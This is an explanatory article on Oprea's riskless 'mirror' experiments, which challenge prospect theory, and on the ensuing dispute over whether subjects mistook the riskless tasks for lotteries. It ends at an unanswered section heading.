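# Oprea's "Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity" and the Debate over Prospect Theory

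## What does prospect theory say, and how can it be tested without risk?

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, and it has influenced economics and psychology more than any of its rivals. Researchers now dispute what the evidence behind it measures. The dispute began when the economist Ryan Oprea reported in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) that people undervalue a certain payment of $22.50 if an experimenter describes it as the average of 100 boxes, 90 holding $25 and 10 empty. People undervalue a gamble on the same boxes by a similar amount, and economists had usually attributed that undervaluation to a dislike of risk.

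In this literature, a lottery is any gamble with stated payoffs and probabilities. Its expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so a 90% chance of $25 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.9 × $25 = $22.50. People may value the lottery differently. A cautious person might prefer a sure $20 to the lottery, while someone who enjoys gambling might turn down a sure $23 for it. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they consider worth the same as the lottery. Economists interpret a certainty equivalent below the expected value as risk aversion and one above it as risk seeking.

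Expected utility theory, the older standard theory, explains a person's attitude to risk entirely by what money is worth to them. It takes probabilities at face value, so a 2% chance of a prize counts exactly twice as much as a 1% chance. If each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, people will value lotteries at less than their expected value, and often they do. But the same people will also pay more than the expected value for a long shot, which the theory has trouble explaining. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed two changes in *Prospect Theory*. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their current position, rather than valuing their final wealth. Second, they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that differs from its probability.

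### The formulas and a worked example

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory to cover lotteries with any number of outcomes and put numbers on it. The value function has one branch for gains and one for losses:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

Here x is the change in dollars from the reference point. The exponents α and β set how quickly each further dollar loses its force. With an exponent of 1 every dollar counts the same, and with an exponent below 1 the second hundred dollars counts for less than the first. The multiplier λ is the extra weight on losses. The weighting function turns a stated probability p into a decision weight w(p):

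w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ applies to gains; for losses, δ replaces it in the same formula. If γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and the curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. Raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, then matters more to people than raising it from 30% to 40%. Economists call this behaviour probability weighting.

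Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. The data came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a lottery, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second set of seven amounts, closer together, narrowed the answer down. The students received $25 whatever they chose.

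For a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the theory gives a value of w(p) × v(x). The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same value. For a 10% chance of $25, w(0.1) is 0.186 and v(25) is 16.99, so the lottery's value is 3.17. Its certainty equivalent is about $3.70, which is more than the expected value of $2.50. For a 90% chance of $25, the weight is 0.712 and the lottery's value is 12.09. Its certainty equivalent is about $17.00, which is less than the expected value of $22.50. Most of that shortfall comes from the weighting, because the certainty equivalent would be $17.79 even if α were 1 and every dollar counted the same.

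### The fourfold pattern and loss aversion

Applying the same arithmetic to losses completes what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones. They would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely loss, but less than the expected loss to avoid a likely one.

| Lottery | Expected value | Certainty equivalent from the 1992 estimates (rounded) | Apparent attitude |
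|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Risk seeking |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | Risk averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | Risk averse |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | Risk seeking |

The raw answers show this pattern too. The median student in the 1992 experiment valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, above its expected value of $5, and a 90% chance of $50 at $37, below its expected value of $45. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern, though their individual choices were quite noisy. As Kahneman and Tversky had suggested, overweighting small probabilities may be one reason people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

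Loss aversion shows up in lotteries that mix gains with losses. Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $25 acceptable, and the median answer was $61. For a possible loss of $100, it was $202. People seem to give a loss about twice the weight of a gain of the same size, and later estimates are similar. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of this ratio from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955.

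*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters from 166 papers. The averages support both the curved value function and the flattened response to probability. But the individual estimates vary widely, and most of the variation in the response to probability remains unexplained. The best single predictor of a study's estimates was the method the experimenters used to elicit people's choices. This is a problem if the parameters are meant to describe stable preferences, which should not depend on how the questions are presented.

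The behaviour is well established. Researchers have given the choices from the 1979 paper to people in 19 countries and found nearly all of the original patterns again, so the dispute is about what causes them. Kahneman and Tversky described people's choices without calling them rational, as the economist Peter Wakker insists in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025). Other economists have often read the curves as tastes. On this reading, some people simply dislike losing or enjoy a long shot, and policymakers should respect that as much as a liking for coffee. The other reading is that the curves reflect mistakes. Certainty equivalents for lotteries can't show which reading is right, because either a taste or a mistake could produce the same $17.00.

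### A lottery with the risk taken out

Oprea gets around the problem by removing the risk from a lottery and keeping everything else. Each task starts with a set of 100 boxes. In the task labeled G90, 90 boxes hold $25 each and 10 hold nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opens one box at random and pays out what is inside, which amounts to a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the computer opens all 100 boxes, adds up the contents ($2,250) and divides by 100, so the subject always gets $22.50. Oprea calls this second object the deterministic mirror of the lottery, or mirror for short. It is described like the lottery but pays the lottery's expected value for certain. Because the mirror is already certain, Oprea uses the term "simplicity equivalent" instead of "certainty equivalent" for the plainly stated amount that a person treats as worth the same as the mirror.

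Oprea measured both kinds of value with price lists. A price list is a table in which every row offers a choice between the boxes and a sure amount of money. In G90, the sure amount rises by $1 from row to row. At some row the subject switches from the boxes to the sure amount, and the software allows only one switch. The midpoint between the sure amounts just before and after the switch counts as the subject's valuation. If the computer later draws a row for payment, the subject gets whatever they chose in it.

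Someone who switches at $17 when valuing the lottery isn't necessarily making an error. They give up an average of $22.50 but avoid a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing, and no outsider can say how much avoiding that chance is worth to them. The mirror carries no such risk, so the same switch only loses money. The person takes $17 in that row when the boxes would have paid $22.50, a loss of $5.50, and loses smaller amounts in the later rows up to $22. Overvaluing the mirror loses money too, since someone who keeps the boxes until the $25 row has turned down $23 and $24 for $22.50. The only switch that never loses money is between $22 and $23, and its midpoint is $22.50. Every other switch point involves at least one choice that economists call dominated, meaning that another available choice is better whatever happens.

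If tastes for risk produce the fourfold pattern, the pattern should disappear in mirrors. If it survives there, something else can produce it. Oprea's candidate is complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what an option is worth. A lottery and its mirror share that difficulty, because the subject has to reduce 100 boxes to one number in both. The opposite experiment would keep the risk and remove the complexity. Oprea thought that harder, because an experimenter can remove risk by changing the payment rule but has no sure way to tell when a lottery has become easy to value.

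Errors in valuing mirrors would not alone prove that the same errors drive how people value lotteries. People might misjudge mirrors for one reason and dislike risk for another. Oprea therefore had the same subjects value both, to see whether the people who make the largest errors on mirrors also show the strongest prospect-theory pattern in lotteries.

### The main experiment

Five of the 12 tasks involve gains (G10, G25, G50, G75 and G90), and the number in each label is how many of the 100 boxes contain $25. Another five, L10 to L90, have −$25 in the same numbers of boxes. The last two, A10 and A15, mix gains and losses. The eight gain and loss tasks other than G50 and L50 test the fourfold pattern. Oprea counts 25% as a low probability, but under the 1992 estimates a 25% chance of $25 is worth about $6.10, just below its expected value of $6.25. Clear overvaluing at 25% would therefore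 go somewhat beyond what those estimates imply. Oprea calls the fourfold pattern and loss aversion together the classical pattern.

Each subject did all 12 tasks as lotteries and all 12 as mirrors, plus two repeats of each kind, for a total of 28 price lists. The order of the two sets was random, and subjects didn't learn of the second until they had finished the first, so Oprea could also compare people who had seen only lotteries with people who had seen only mirrors. The two versions had almost the same instructions and screens, but the mirror instructions didn't mention probability or chance. This similarity keeps the mental work equal but makes it easier to mistake a mirror for a lottery, so subjects had to answer comprehension questions about the payment rule before each set.

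The main treatment ran in April 2023 with 184 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Another 489 people took part in variants and in an earlier run. Subjects in the main treatment got $6 for taking part, and one in five also received the outcome of one row of one price list. To cover possible losses, Oprea gave them a starting sum that depended on the task: $5 for gains, $30 for losses, $15 for A10 and $20 for A15. The median subject took 27.5 minutes, and average earnings were $13.11 an hour. These stakes are ordinary for an online experiment, but they are low. Any one price list had less than a 1% chance of affecting a given subject's pay, so a careless answer cost very little on average.

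In the loss-aversion tasks, unlike the others, the sure option stays fixed and the gamble changes from row to row. In A10 the sure option is $0, and the gamble is an even chance of losing $10 or winning an amount that rises in $2 steps. A person who weighed gains and losses equally and didn't mind risk would accept once the possible gain passed $10. Suppose someone needs a gain of $18. If the gain and the loss just balance at that point, then 0.5 × $18 = 0.5 × λ × $10, and the loss weight λ is 1.8. (This λ is cruder than the one in the value function above because it ignores curvature and probability weights.) Needing $18 may be reasonable with a real gamble, because the person has an even chance of losing $10.

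The mirror of the same gamble has 50 boxes holding $18 and 50 holding −$10, and it pays the subject the average, $4, for certain. In the previous row, where the possible gain was $16, the mirror would have paid a certain $3, and this person chose $0 instead. Every mirror in the list pays at least $0 once the gain reaches $10, so a dislike of losses gives no reason to require a larger gain.

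## What did people do when the risk was removed?

Oprea's subjects valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, showing the usual fourfold pattern with both. In each of the eight tasks that test the pattern, valuations differed from expected value in the predicted direction, and the difference was statistically significant under both payment rules.

Loss aversion also persisted without risk. With lotteries, subjects held out for gains that implied a loss weight λ between 1.5 and nearly 2. With mirrors, they also held out for larger gains than they needed. A general dislike of 50/50 splits can't explain this, because subjects gave up $3.02 more in expected earnings to avoid an even-chance lottery that mixed gains with losses than to avoid one that didn't. For mirrors, the difference was $3.22.

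### How close was the match?

Oprea compared each subject's valuation of a lottery with the same subject's valuation of its mirror. The median difference was zero in all 12 tasks. The average differences were small and in no consistent direction, and among the ten tasks that make up the classical pattern, only G75 showed a difference distinguishable from chance. This doesn't prove that the valuations are equal, because answers this noisy can hide a modest gap. The clearest gap was in G50, a task outside the classical pattern, where people erred in opposite directions on lotteries and mirrors.

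The headline figures of 97% and 80% come from a different calculation. For each task, Oprea added up the subjects' deviations from expected value, counting those in the direction of the classical pattern as positive and those in the opposite direction as negative. He then divided the total for mirrors by the total for lotteries. Some of the resulting ratios were above 100% and some below, but they averaged 97% for the eight fourfold tasks and 80% for the two loss-aversion tasks. Because the 80% is based on only two tasks, Oprea couldn't tell whether loss aversion is really weaker in mirrors or whether the gap was sampling variation.

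These ratios describe the group, not the individuals in it. Suppose three people undervalue a lottery by $4, undervalue it by $6 and overvalue it by $1, for a total undervaluation of 4 + 6 − 1 = $9. If the same three people undervalue the mirror by $0, $5 and $4, the total is also $9 and the ratio is 100%, even though none of them gave the two the same value. For the same reason, a ratio of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of what people do with lotteries is error.

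### Did the same people make both errors?

Oprea averaged each subject's deviations across tasks, once for mirrors and once for lotteries, and correlated the two averages. The correlation was 0.68 for the size of deviations regardless of direction, and 0.62 for how far people deviated in the direction of the classical pattern. The second figure means that differences between people in mirrors statistically account for about 38% (0.62 squared) of the differences between them in lotteries. The correlation was 0.63 for the fourfold pattern alone and 0.50 for loss aversion. Oprea regards these figures as lower bounds because random noise in each measure tends to weaken a correlation. When asked afterwards, 75% of subjects said they had used identical or mostly similar strategies for both kinds of task.

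Oprea (2025) explained to critics in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the argument about lotteries rests on this correlation between people's behavior in the two tasks, not on the similar averages. The number of mistakes people make in mirrors depends on how hard the experimenter makes the task. If the screen displayed the expected value, mistakes in mirrors should largely disappear, but someone valuing a lottery would still have to work out how much the risk bothers them. The similar averages could therefore be an accident of this particular design, but that would be less likely if the same people also stood out in both tasks.

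The 2024 article also sorts subjects into groups. It counts a subject as showing the pattern in mirrors if their average valuation deviated in the pattern's direction by at least one row of the price list. It counts them as showing the pattern more strongly in lotteries if their average deviation there was at least one row larger than in mirrors.

| | No stronger in lotteries | Stronger in lotteries |
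|---|---|---|
| Pattern in mirrors | 59% | 22% |
| No pattern in mirrors | about 4% | 14% |

The top row adds up to 82% before rounding. If tastes for risk were the whole explanation, everyone who showed the pattern would be in the bottom right cell, among the 14% who showed it only in lotteries. The thresholds are rough, since one row is usually just $1, and someone whose deviation grew by 90 cents in lotteries would count as no different. But changing the thresholds slightly probably wouldn't turn 14% into a majority.

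### Checking other explanations

Subjects might have carried habits over from lotteries to mirrors, so Oprea looked only at the first set of tasks each person did. The results were nearly identical. The correlation in the direction of the pattern was also similar for both orders, at 0.61 among people who began with mirrors and 0.64 among those who began with lotteries.

Another worry was that the price lists themselves might produce the pattern. A further 100 people on Prolific typed in the most they would pay for the boxes, or to avoid them if they held losses. The computer then drew a random price, and the purchase went through at that price if it was no higher than the typed amount. Because the typed amount determines only whether people buy, not the price, they do best by typing their true value. The pattern appeared again in both lotteries and mirrors. In both, deviations were much larger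 at high probabilities than with the price lists, and somewhat smaller at low ones.

Changing the method moved valuations by $2.96 on average, while removing the risk moved them by only $0.74. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the valuations reflect stable tastes for risk, because they should then depend more on whether risk is present than on the format of the question. Part of the $2.96 may come from the loss-aversion tasks, which Oprea had to redesign for the new method. But in every task, changing the method had at least twice as large an effect as removing the risk.

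To test whether the arithmetic was too hard, Oprea gave 90 other subjects four boxes instead of 100, so that a 75% chance became three boxes out of four, and in some tasks used $20 instead of $25. Averaging three boxes of $20 and one empty box gives $15, which most adults can work out in their heads. The errors barely shrank, and only one of ten comparisons with the 100-box version showed a significant difference. Subjects were also at their own computers and could have used a calculator. Oprea concludes that people are avoiding the effort of setting the problem up carefully, rather than the arithmetic. However, people who get such an easy average wrong may not have realised that they would be paid the average, which would weaken the experiment.

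The most demanding check used 113 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They took part in supervised video sessions where they could ask questions, and they answered four times as many comprehension questions. Every student, rather than one subject in five, was paid based on their choices, which made the stakes five times as high. The fourfold pattern shrank in both lotteries and mirrors, but more in mirrors.

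| Version | Subjects | Fourfold pattern in mirrors, relative to lotteries | Loss aversion in mirrors, relative to lotteries | Correlation in the direction of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main treatment | 184 | 97% | 80% | 0.62 |
| Typed prices | 100 | 99% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Students, higher stakes | 113 | 82% | 54% | 0.50 |
| Earlier run | 186 | 97% | 64% | 0.59 |

The earlier run was the same as the main treatment except for a typo in one example in the instructions. Oprea repeated the experiment after a referee noticed the typo.

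The fourfold result holds up well across these versions, but the loss-aversion result is weaker. The students showed only about half as much loss aversion in mirrors as in lotteries. They were more loss averse than the main sample in lotteries but not in mirrors, which Oprea reads as a possible sign of a real dislike of losses on top of the errors. The gap between lotteries and mirrors could also arise because risk makes a problem harder to think about. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. When the object was worth its expected value for certain, overbidding was 20 percentage points less common. If risk adds mistakes, some of the gap is also error, and the mirrors understate the error in lotteries.

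### Haste and inconsistency

The people who showed the classical pattern most strongly also tended to decide fastest and to give different answers when the same task came up twice. They did worse on a cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. They were also more likely to say that they had paid little attention, had guessed, or doubted that their choices were best for them. Mathematical training made little difference.

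All of this was also true of lotteries. Oprea calculated how strongly each of these measures, along with a few others such as gender, predicted the pattern in mirrors and in lotteries, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94. People who rushed and contradicted themselves were the most likely to undervalue a 90% chance of $25, which would be odd if this were a considered preference. Impulsive people may also feel differently about risk, but carelessness is the simpler explanation.

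### What Oprea concludes

Oprea concludes that people don't readily know what even a simple lottery is worth to them. Working it out takes effort, so many people use shortcuts, and these shortcuts produce much of the classical pattern. A lottery valuation is therefore an unreliable guide to someone's preferences.

In a footnote, Oprea limits the word "preferences" to the ranking of options that matters for a person's welfare, whereas economists often use it for whatever people choose. Wakker blames this narrow usage for much of the confusion about the article, since many readers took the article to show that people don't behave as prospect theory describes. The word "mistake" also needs care, because Oprea allows that a shortcut may be sensible given the effort it saves.

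Oprea explicitly does not claim that people lack tastes for risk, or even for avoiding losses. He also does not claim that people will misvalue every riskless payment with several parts, or that they will always value mirrors and lotteries alike. He expects the two valuations to differ more in some settings than they did in this experiment.

The title *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* suggests that complexity is the only influence on decisions under risk. Oprea later rejected that reading, explaining that the title meant "decisions under risk tend to also be decisions under complexity". This milder claim fits the data better, especially the data on loss aversion. But the original article encouraged the stronger reading. At one point it describes the pattern as "a response not to risk but rather to the complexity of valuation", and Wakker complains that its early sections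 overstate a similarity that the later ones qualify.

### The disputed step

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A mirror pays a fixed amount for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.
2. People's mistakes in mirrors mostly run in the direction of the classical pattern.
3. Mirrors contain no risk, so tastes for risk can't explain these mistakes. The difficulty of valuing the boxes can.
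4. People deviate in the same direction in lotteries, and those who do so most in mirrors also tend to do so most in lotteries.
5. Therefore the same difficulty causes much of the classical pattern in lotteries.

The dispute is mainly about the move from 4 to 5, from the claim that risky and riskless choices are similar and correlated to the claim that they have the same cause. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call this kind of inference pattern matching. They list six hypotheses that could explain why the two kinds of choices look alike, and only three of them imply that people could make better risky choices.

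One rival explanation is careless answering. Uri Simonsohn points out on the research blog Data Colada that someone who picks a row near the middle of every price list will overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance, whichever payment rule applies. If some subjects do this and others don't, valuations of lotteries and mirrors will be correlated. Oprea accepts that this may be happening but counts it as one of the shortcuts he designed the mirrors to detect. On that view, carelessness supports the conclusion about these subjects, but it supports a conclusion about prospect theory in general only if people in earlier experiments were similarly careless, which Simonsohn denies.

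A more damaging possibility is that subjects thought the mirrors were lotteries. Step 3 would then fail, because people who believe a riskless task is risky can express a taste for risk in it. They would value lotteries and mirrors alike, and the most risk-averse people in one task would be the most risk-averse in the other. Behavior in both tasks would then have the same cause, the taste for risk that Oprea set out to remove.

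## Did subjects mistake the riskless tasks for lotteries?

In early 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu posted a reanalysis of Oprea's data, arguing that many subjects hadn't understood the mirrors. They started with the comprehension questions, which described 100 boxes, 50 holding $16 and 50 empty. Oprea explains that each question asked for the chance of earning a particular amount, and subjects could answer 0%, 50% or 100%.

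| What is the chance of earning this amount? | Right answer for the lottery | Right answer for the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 50% | 0% |
| $8 | 0% | 100% |
| $4 | 0% | 0% |
| $0 | 50% | 0% |

The lottery pays $16 half the time, while the mirror always pays the average, $8. Someone who thinks the mirror has a 50% chance of paying $16 may believe that the computer will open only one box. Mistaking a riskless task for a lottery is called payoff confusion.

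According to Data Colada, 75% of subjects got at least one of the eight questions wrong. The median valuations of the other 25% matched expected value for mirrors but followed prospect theory for lotteries. Most of these subjects' individual valuations did the same. If complexity produces prospect theory's pattern in both kinds of task, it is odd that people who understood the rules showed it only when there was risk.

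The 75% figure somewhat overstates the confusion, because it includes anyone who got even one of the eight questions wrong. Someone with a 5% chance of a careless error on each question would have a 34% chance of making at least one. But for careless errors alone to produce the 75% figure, the chance of error would have to be about 16% per question, which is high for questions with three possible answers.

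The critics also counted dominance violations. About 21% of Oprea's subjects valued 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among the error-free subjects, the rate was 12.4%, higher than in any of the earlier studies the critics examined. These violations suggest that many people were careless or lost, but they aren't evidence of payoff confusion, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery should still prefer 90 full boxes to 10. They are more relevant to whether Oprea's subjects resemble those in earlier experiments.

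Oprea has not yet fully answered this point. He thinks the critics' selection of earlier studies is small, and says his findings are similar in the part of the data with the fewest violations. He planned to reply more fully once the critique was published, but in March 2026 Bernheim and colleagues were still citing both the critique and his initial reply as working papers.

### Mean or median?

Oprea first replies that the critics' main result depends on using medians. In all ten tasks, the same error-free subjects' mean valuation of mirrors still differs from expected value in the direction of the classical pattern (p < 0.001 in each). About three quarters of these subjects' deviations are in that direction, as in the full sample. The correlation between subjects' behavior in mirrors and lotteries also barely changes.

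Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 100 people value the mirror G90, which pays $22.50, and 52 of them get it exactly right, 36 undervalue it by $6 and 12 overvalue it by $2. The median valuation is $22.50, so the typical person makes no mistake. The mean is only $20.58, because three quarters of the mistakes are undervaluations, and those are also larger.

Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, accepts that the median is a reasonable statistic but objects that it hides this imbalance. He argues that the mean is a better test of his claim, which was that people's mistakes in mirrors tend to follow the classical pattern. He also considers the median fragile, because the median mirror valuation already shows the pattern among subjects who made only one or two errors on the questions. The critics could answer that those subjects are more likely to have been confused.

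The median is a better measure than the mean of what a typical person does once they understand the task. The median error-free subject showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as we would expect if risk preferences caused it. The mean is also easy to distort. The price list for G90 lets subjects overvalue the mirror by at most about $2.50 but undervalue it by far more, so even random answers would lower the mean.

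The correlation among error-free subjects is harder for the critics to explain. These subjects were the least likely to have mistaken a mirror for a lottery, yet those who deviated most in one task still tended to deviate most in the other. A minority answering carelessly could produce this correlation without any confusion about payoffs.

### Did the questions remove the confusion?

The second reply is that a high error count on the comprehension questions may be a sign of low effort, which is part of Oprea's own explanation for the classical pattern. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says that the questions were meant to train confusion away. The software corrected wrong answers and wouldn't let subjects continue until they had found the right one. Subjects earned nothing for getting a question right the first time, so some may have just clicked until the software let them through.

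The answers give this some support:

- The error rate on the mirror questions that can detect payoff confusion fell by more than half between the first and the last. By then it was slightly below the rate for the $4 question, where payoff confusion can't be the cause because the right answer is 0% under both rules.
- Only 46% of the errors on mirror questions were answers that a payoff-confused person would give.
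- Only 10% of subjects gave such answers to all three of the relevant mirror questions.

If Oprea excludes only subjects who meet one of these narrower definitions of confusion, even the median mirror valuation shows the classical pattern. If one subject in ten was still confused when the real tasks began, payoff confusion could explain only a small part of the pattern in mirrors.

The falling error rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the software had confirmed that the mirror had a 100% chance of paying $8, a subject could get the last two questions right by elimination, since every other amount must have a 0% chance, without understanding why the mirror pays $8. The student sample is more convincing because those subjects answered 12 further questions about other sets of boxes. Their error rates stayed low, and they still showed most of the fourfold pattern in mirrors.

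Oprea also points out that subjects who made more errors on the questions showed a stronger classical pattern in both mirrors and lotteries. Payoff confusion, or mistaking mirrors for lotteries, should affect only mirrors, while a general lack of effort would affect both. This is a good reason not to treat the error count as a pure measure of payoff confusion, but some low-effort subjects may also have been confused about the payoffs.

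The critics also subtracted each subject's mirror deviations from the same subject's lottery deviations and treated the remainder as a possible taste for risk. Oprea notes that little remained, and that the method makes sense only if the mirror deviations are mistakes that also occur in lotteries. If subjects had been expressing a real taste for risk in both tasks, the subtraction would remove the taste the critics wanted to measure.

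### Simpler choices

Price lists are demanding for subjects. An experimenter can instead offer a binary choice, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25. Someone who picks at random will choose each option half the time, so carelessness alone can't be mistaken for a preference for either.

Wu, one of the four critics, ran a binary-choice experiment with both lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The lottery results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only half the people accepted the 10% lottery. Still, random answers can't explain why people treated lotteries and mirrors differently.

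Oprea cites in his defense a 2024 article by Ferdinand Vieider in *Management Science*, which he described in March 2025 as the only other published paper with a mirror design like his own. He writes that it had few dominance violations but very similar findings. If so, Oprea's result doesn't depend on unusually careless subjects. But a low rate of dominance violations can't rule out payoff confusion, for the reason given above.

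### Asking subjects what they thought they were choosing

Bernheim and colleagues tested for payoff confusion more directly. In their main experiment, 999 people on Prolific chose between bags of colored tickets. In a typical risky task, one bag paid $23 for certain and the other had an 80% chance of paying $30, for an expected value of $24. The certain amount was $1 above the lottery's expected value in half the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about expected value would choose the safe bag 50% of the time. Choosing it more often is a sign of small-stakes risk aversion, an unwillingness to take risks even over a few dollars.

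The experiment also tested the common ratio effect. Multiplying both chances in the example by 0.2 gives a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this shouldn't change anyone's preference. Someone who prefers the certain $23 must have u(23) > 0.8 × u(30), where u is the value of money to them and u(0) = 0. Multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives 0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30), so they should still prefer the $23 option. In practice, many people switch to the riskier option once both chances are small. The size of the effect is the drop in the percentage of people choosing the safer option.

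In the riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, and subjects had to work some of the amounts out. The choice above became one between $23 and 0.8 × $30, or $24, both for certain. The "safe" option was the amount stated plainly, and choosing it was a mistake because it paid $1 less.

Subjects also filled in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each color and what it would pay. One group did this after making all their choices, and the other did it just before each choice. A subject who wrote different payments for different tickets in a riskless bag had described it as a lottery.

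People who filled in the tables beforehand made this mistake in 12% of riskless tasks, and the reverse mistake in only 1% of risky tasks. Subjects spent longer on the tables where they made the mistake (93 seconds compared with 71), so haste doesn't seem to be the reason.

The table below gives the main results, including those of two follow-up experiments. A "safe" share of 50% means no bias in either direction.

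| Group | "Safe" choices, risky tasks | "Safe" choices, riskless tasks | Common ratio effect, risky tasks (points) | Common ratio effect, riskless tasks (points) | Wrong choices, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 | 24% |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 | 11% |
| Of these, riskless tasks described as risky | – | 71% | – | 23 | 35% |
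| Of these, riskless tasks not described as risky | – | 53% | – | 4 | 7% |
| Reminder that there was no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 | 20% |
| Display like Oprea's, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 | 31% |
| Display like Oprea's, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 | 27% |

When the tables came at the end, subjects' riskless choices looked much like their risky ones, as Oprea had found with valuations. When subjects had to describe each option before choosing, most of the resemblance disappeared, although their risky choices hardly changed. The remaining bias came largely from riskless tasks that subjects had described as risky. They chose the "safe" option 71% of the time in those tasks, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks.

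This comparison alone can't establish cause and effect, because people who misdescribe a task may differ from others in many ways. A wrong table could also reflect a deliberate shortcut or doubt about a calculation. But some subjects could earn a bonus for a correct table, so any of them who knew a task was riskless had a good reason to say so.

### A reminder that there was no risk

The follow-up experiments changed what subjects were told. In the first, 300 people saw a red box beside every riskless task, with a note that the task involved no risk. They chose the "safe" option in 56% of those tasks, about as often as the people who had filled in tables beforehand.

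An obvious objection to these displays is that showing a payment as 0.8 × $30 partly sets up the calculation for the subject, and Oprea thinks that setting the problem up is what people avoid. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 1,200 people and a display modelled on Oprea's. Each color of ticket had a dollar value, and the two payment rules were the same as for Oprea's boxes. Before each set of tasks, subjects answered four comprehension questions based closely on Oprea's. Half of the subjects also got reminders and clearer instructions about which tasks were riskless.

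In the first set of tasks each person did, the reminders and clearer instructions cut the share of "safe" choices in riskless tasks from 60% to 53%. Wrong choices fell less, from 31% to 27%. People who knew there was no risk therefore still made plenty of mistakes, but these mostly stopped favoring the "safe" option. The common ratio effect was weak in these riskless tasks even without the reminders, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

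Some subjects also described their shortcuts in their own words. Without the reminder, 43% of the descriptions of riskless tasks mentioned risk, and with it, 29% did. One subject wrote of a riskless choice, "Option A is more lucrative for me in the moment than the gamble."

As in Oprea's data, 75% of these subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who got them all right chose the "safe" option in 49% of riskless tasks and 81% of risky ones. This result doesn't depend on whether one uses the mean or the median, and it suggests that people who understand a riskless task have no general tendency to treat it as a risky one.

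### What the new experiments say about Oprea's replies

The researchers used their data to test two of Oprea's replies. One was that the software's corrections had cleared up the confusion. In their main experiment, people who got practice questions about the riskless tasks wrong were more likely to later describe those tasks as risky, even though they too had received corrections. The practice questions differed from Oprea's, so this doesn't prove that his corrections failed, but it shows that correcting an answer may not be enough.

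The other reply was that errors on the questions reflect low effort in every task. The researchers argue that, if so, subjects who made no errors should show weaker risk-taking patterns in risky tasks too, but those subjects' patterns were slightly stronger. This test isn't decisive for price lists, where careless answers can imitate the classical pattern. In binary choices, careless answers instead push choices towards 50%, which hides risk aversion. Low effort could therefore explain both Oprea's result and the researchers'.

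Payoff confusion also doesn't explain every biased choice in the riskless tasks. In another experiment, with 375 people, the researchers varied which option required a calculation. When the second option was worth more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first option required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. There was no clear effect when the first option was worth more. People may have distrusted their own arithmetic and preferred an amount they could read off the screen. That preference would make riskless choices look risk averse without implying that anyone's risky choices were mistaken.

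The study also provides less direct evidence on the correlation at the center of Oprea's argument. Among people who faced both a risky task and its riskless counterpart, the correlation between choosing the higher expected value in the risky task and the higher payment in the riskless one was 0.15. It fell to 0.08 among those who filled in the tables beforehand. Both figures are far below Oprea's 0.62, but they are based on single choices, which are much noisier than Oprea's averages over many valuations.

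The experiments are strong evidence that payoff confusion can make riskless choices look like risky ones, and that it did so in a display much like Oprea's. They don't show how much of his own result this confusion explains. Bernheim and colleagues studied binary choices, small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect. They did not ask people to value anything, and none of the tasks involved losses, so they tested neither the full fourfold pattern nor loss aversion. A more direct test of Oprea's result would repeat his price lists with and without the reminder, and ask subjects each time what they thought the boxes would pay.

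## What would such errors mean for prospect theory and research on biases?

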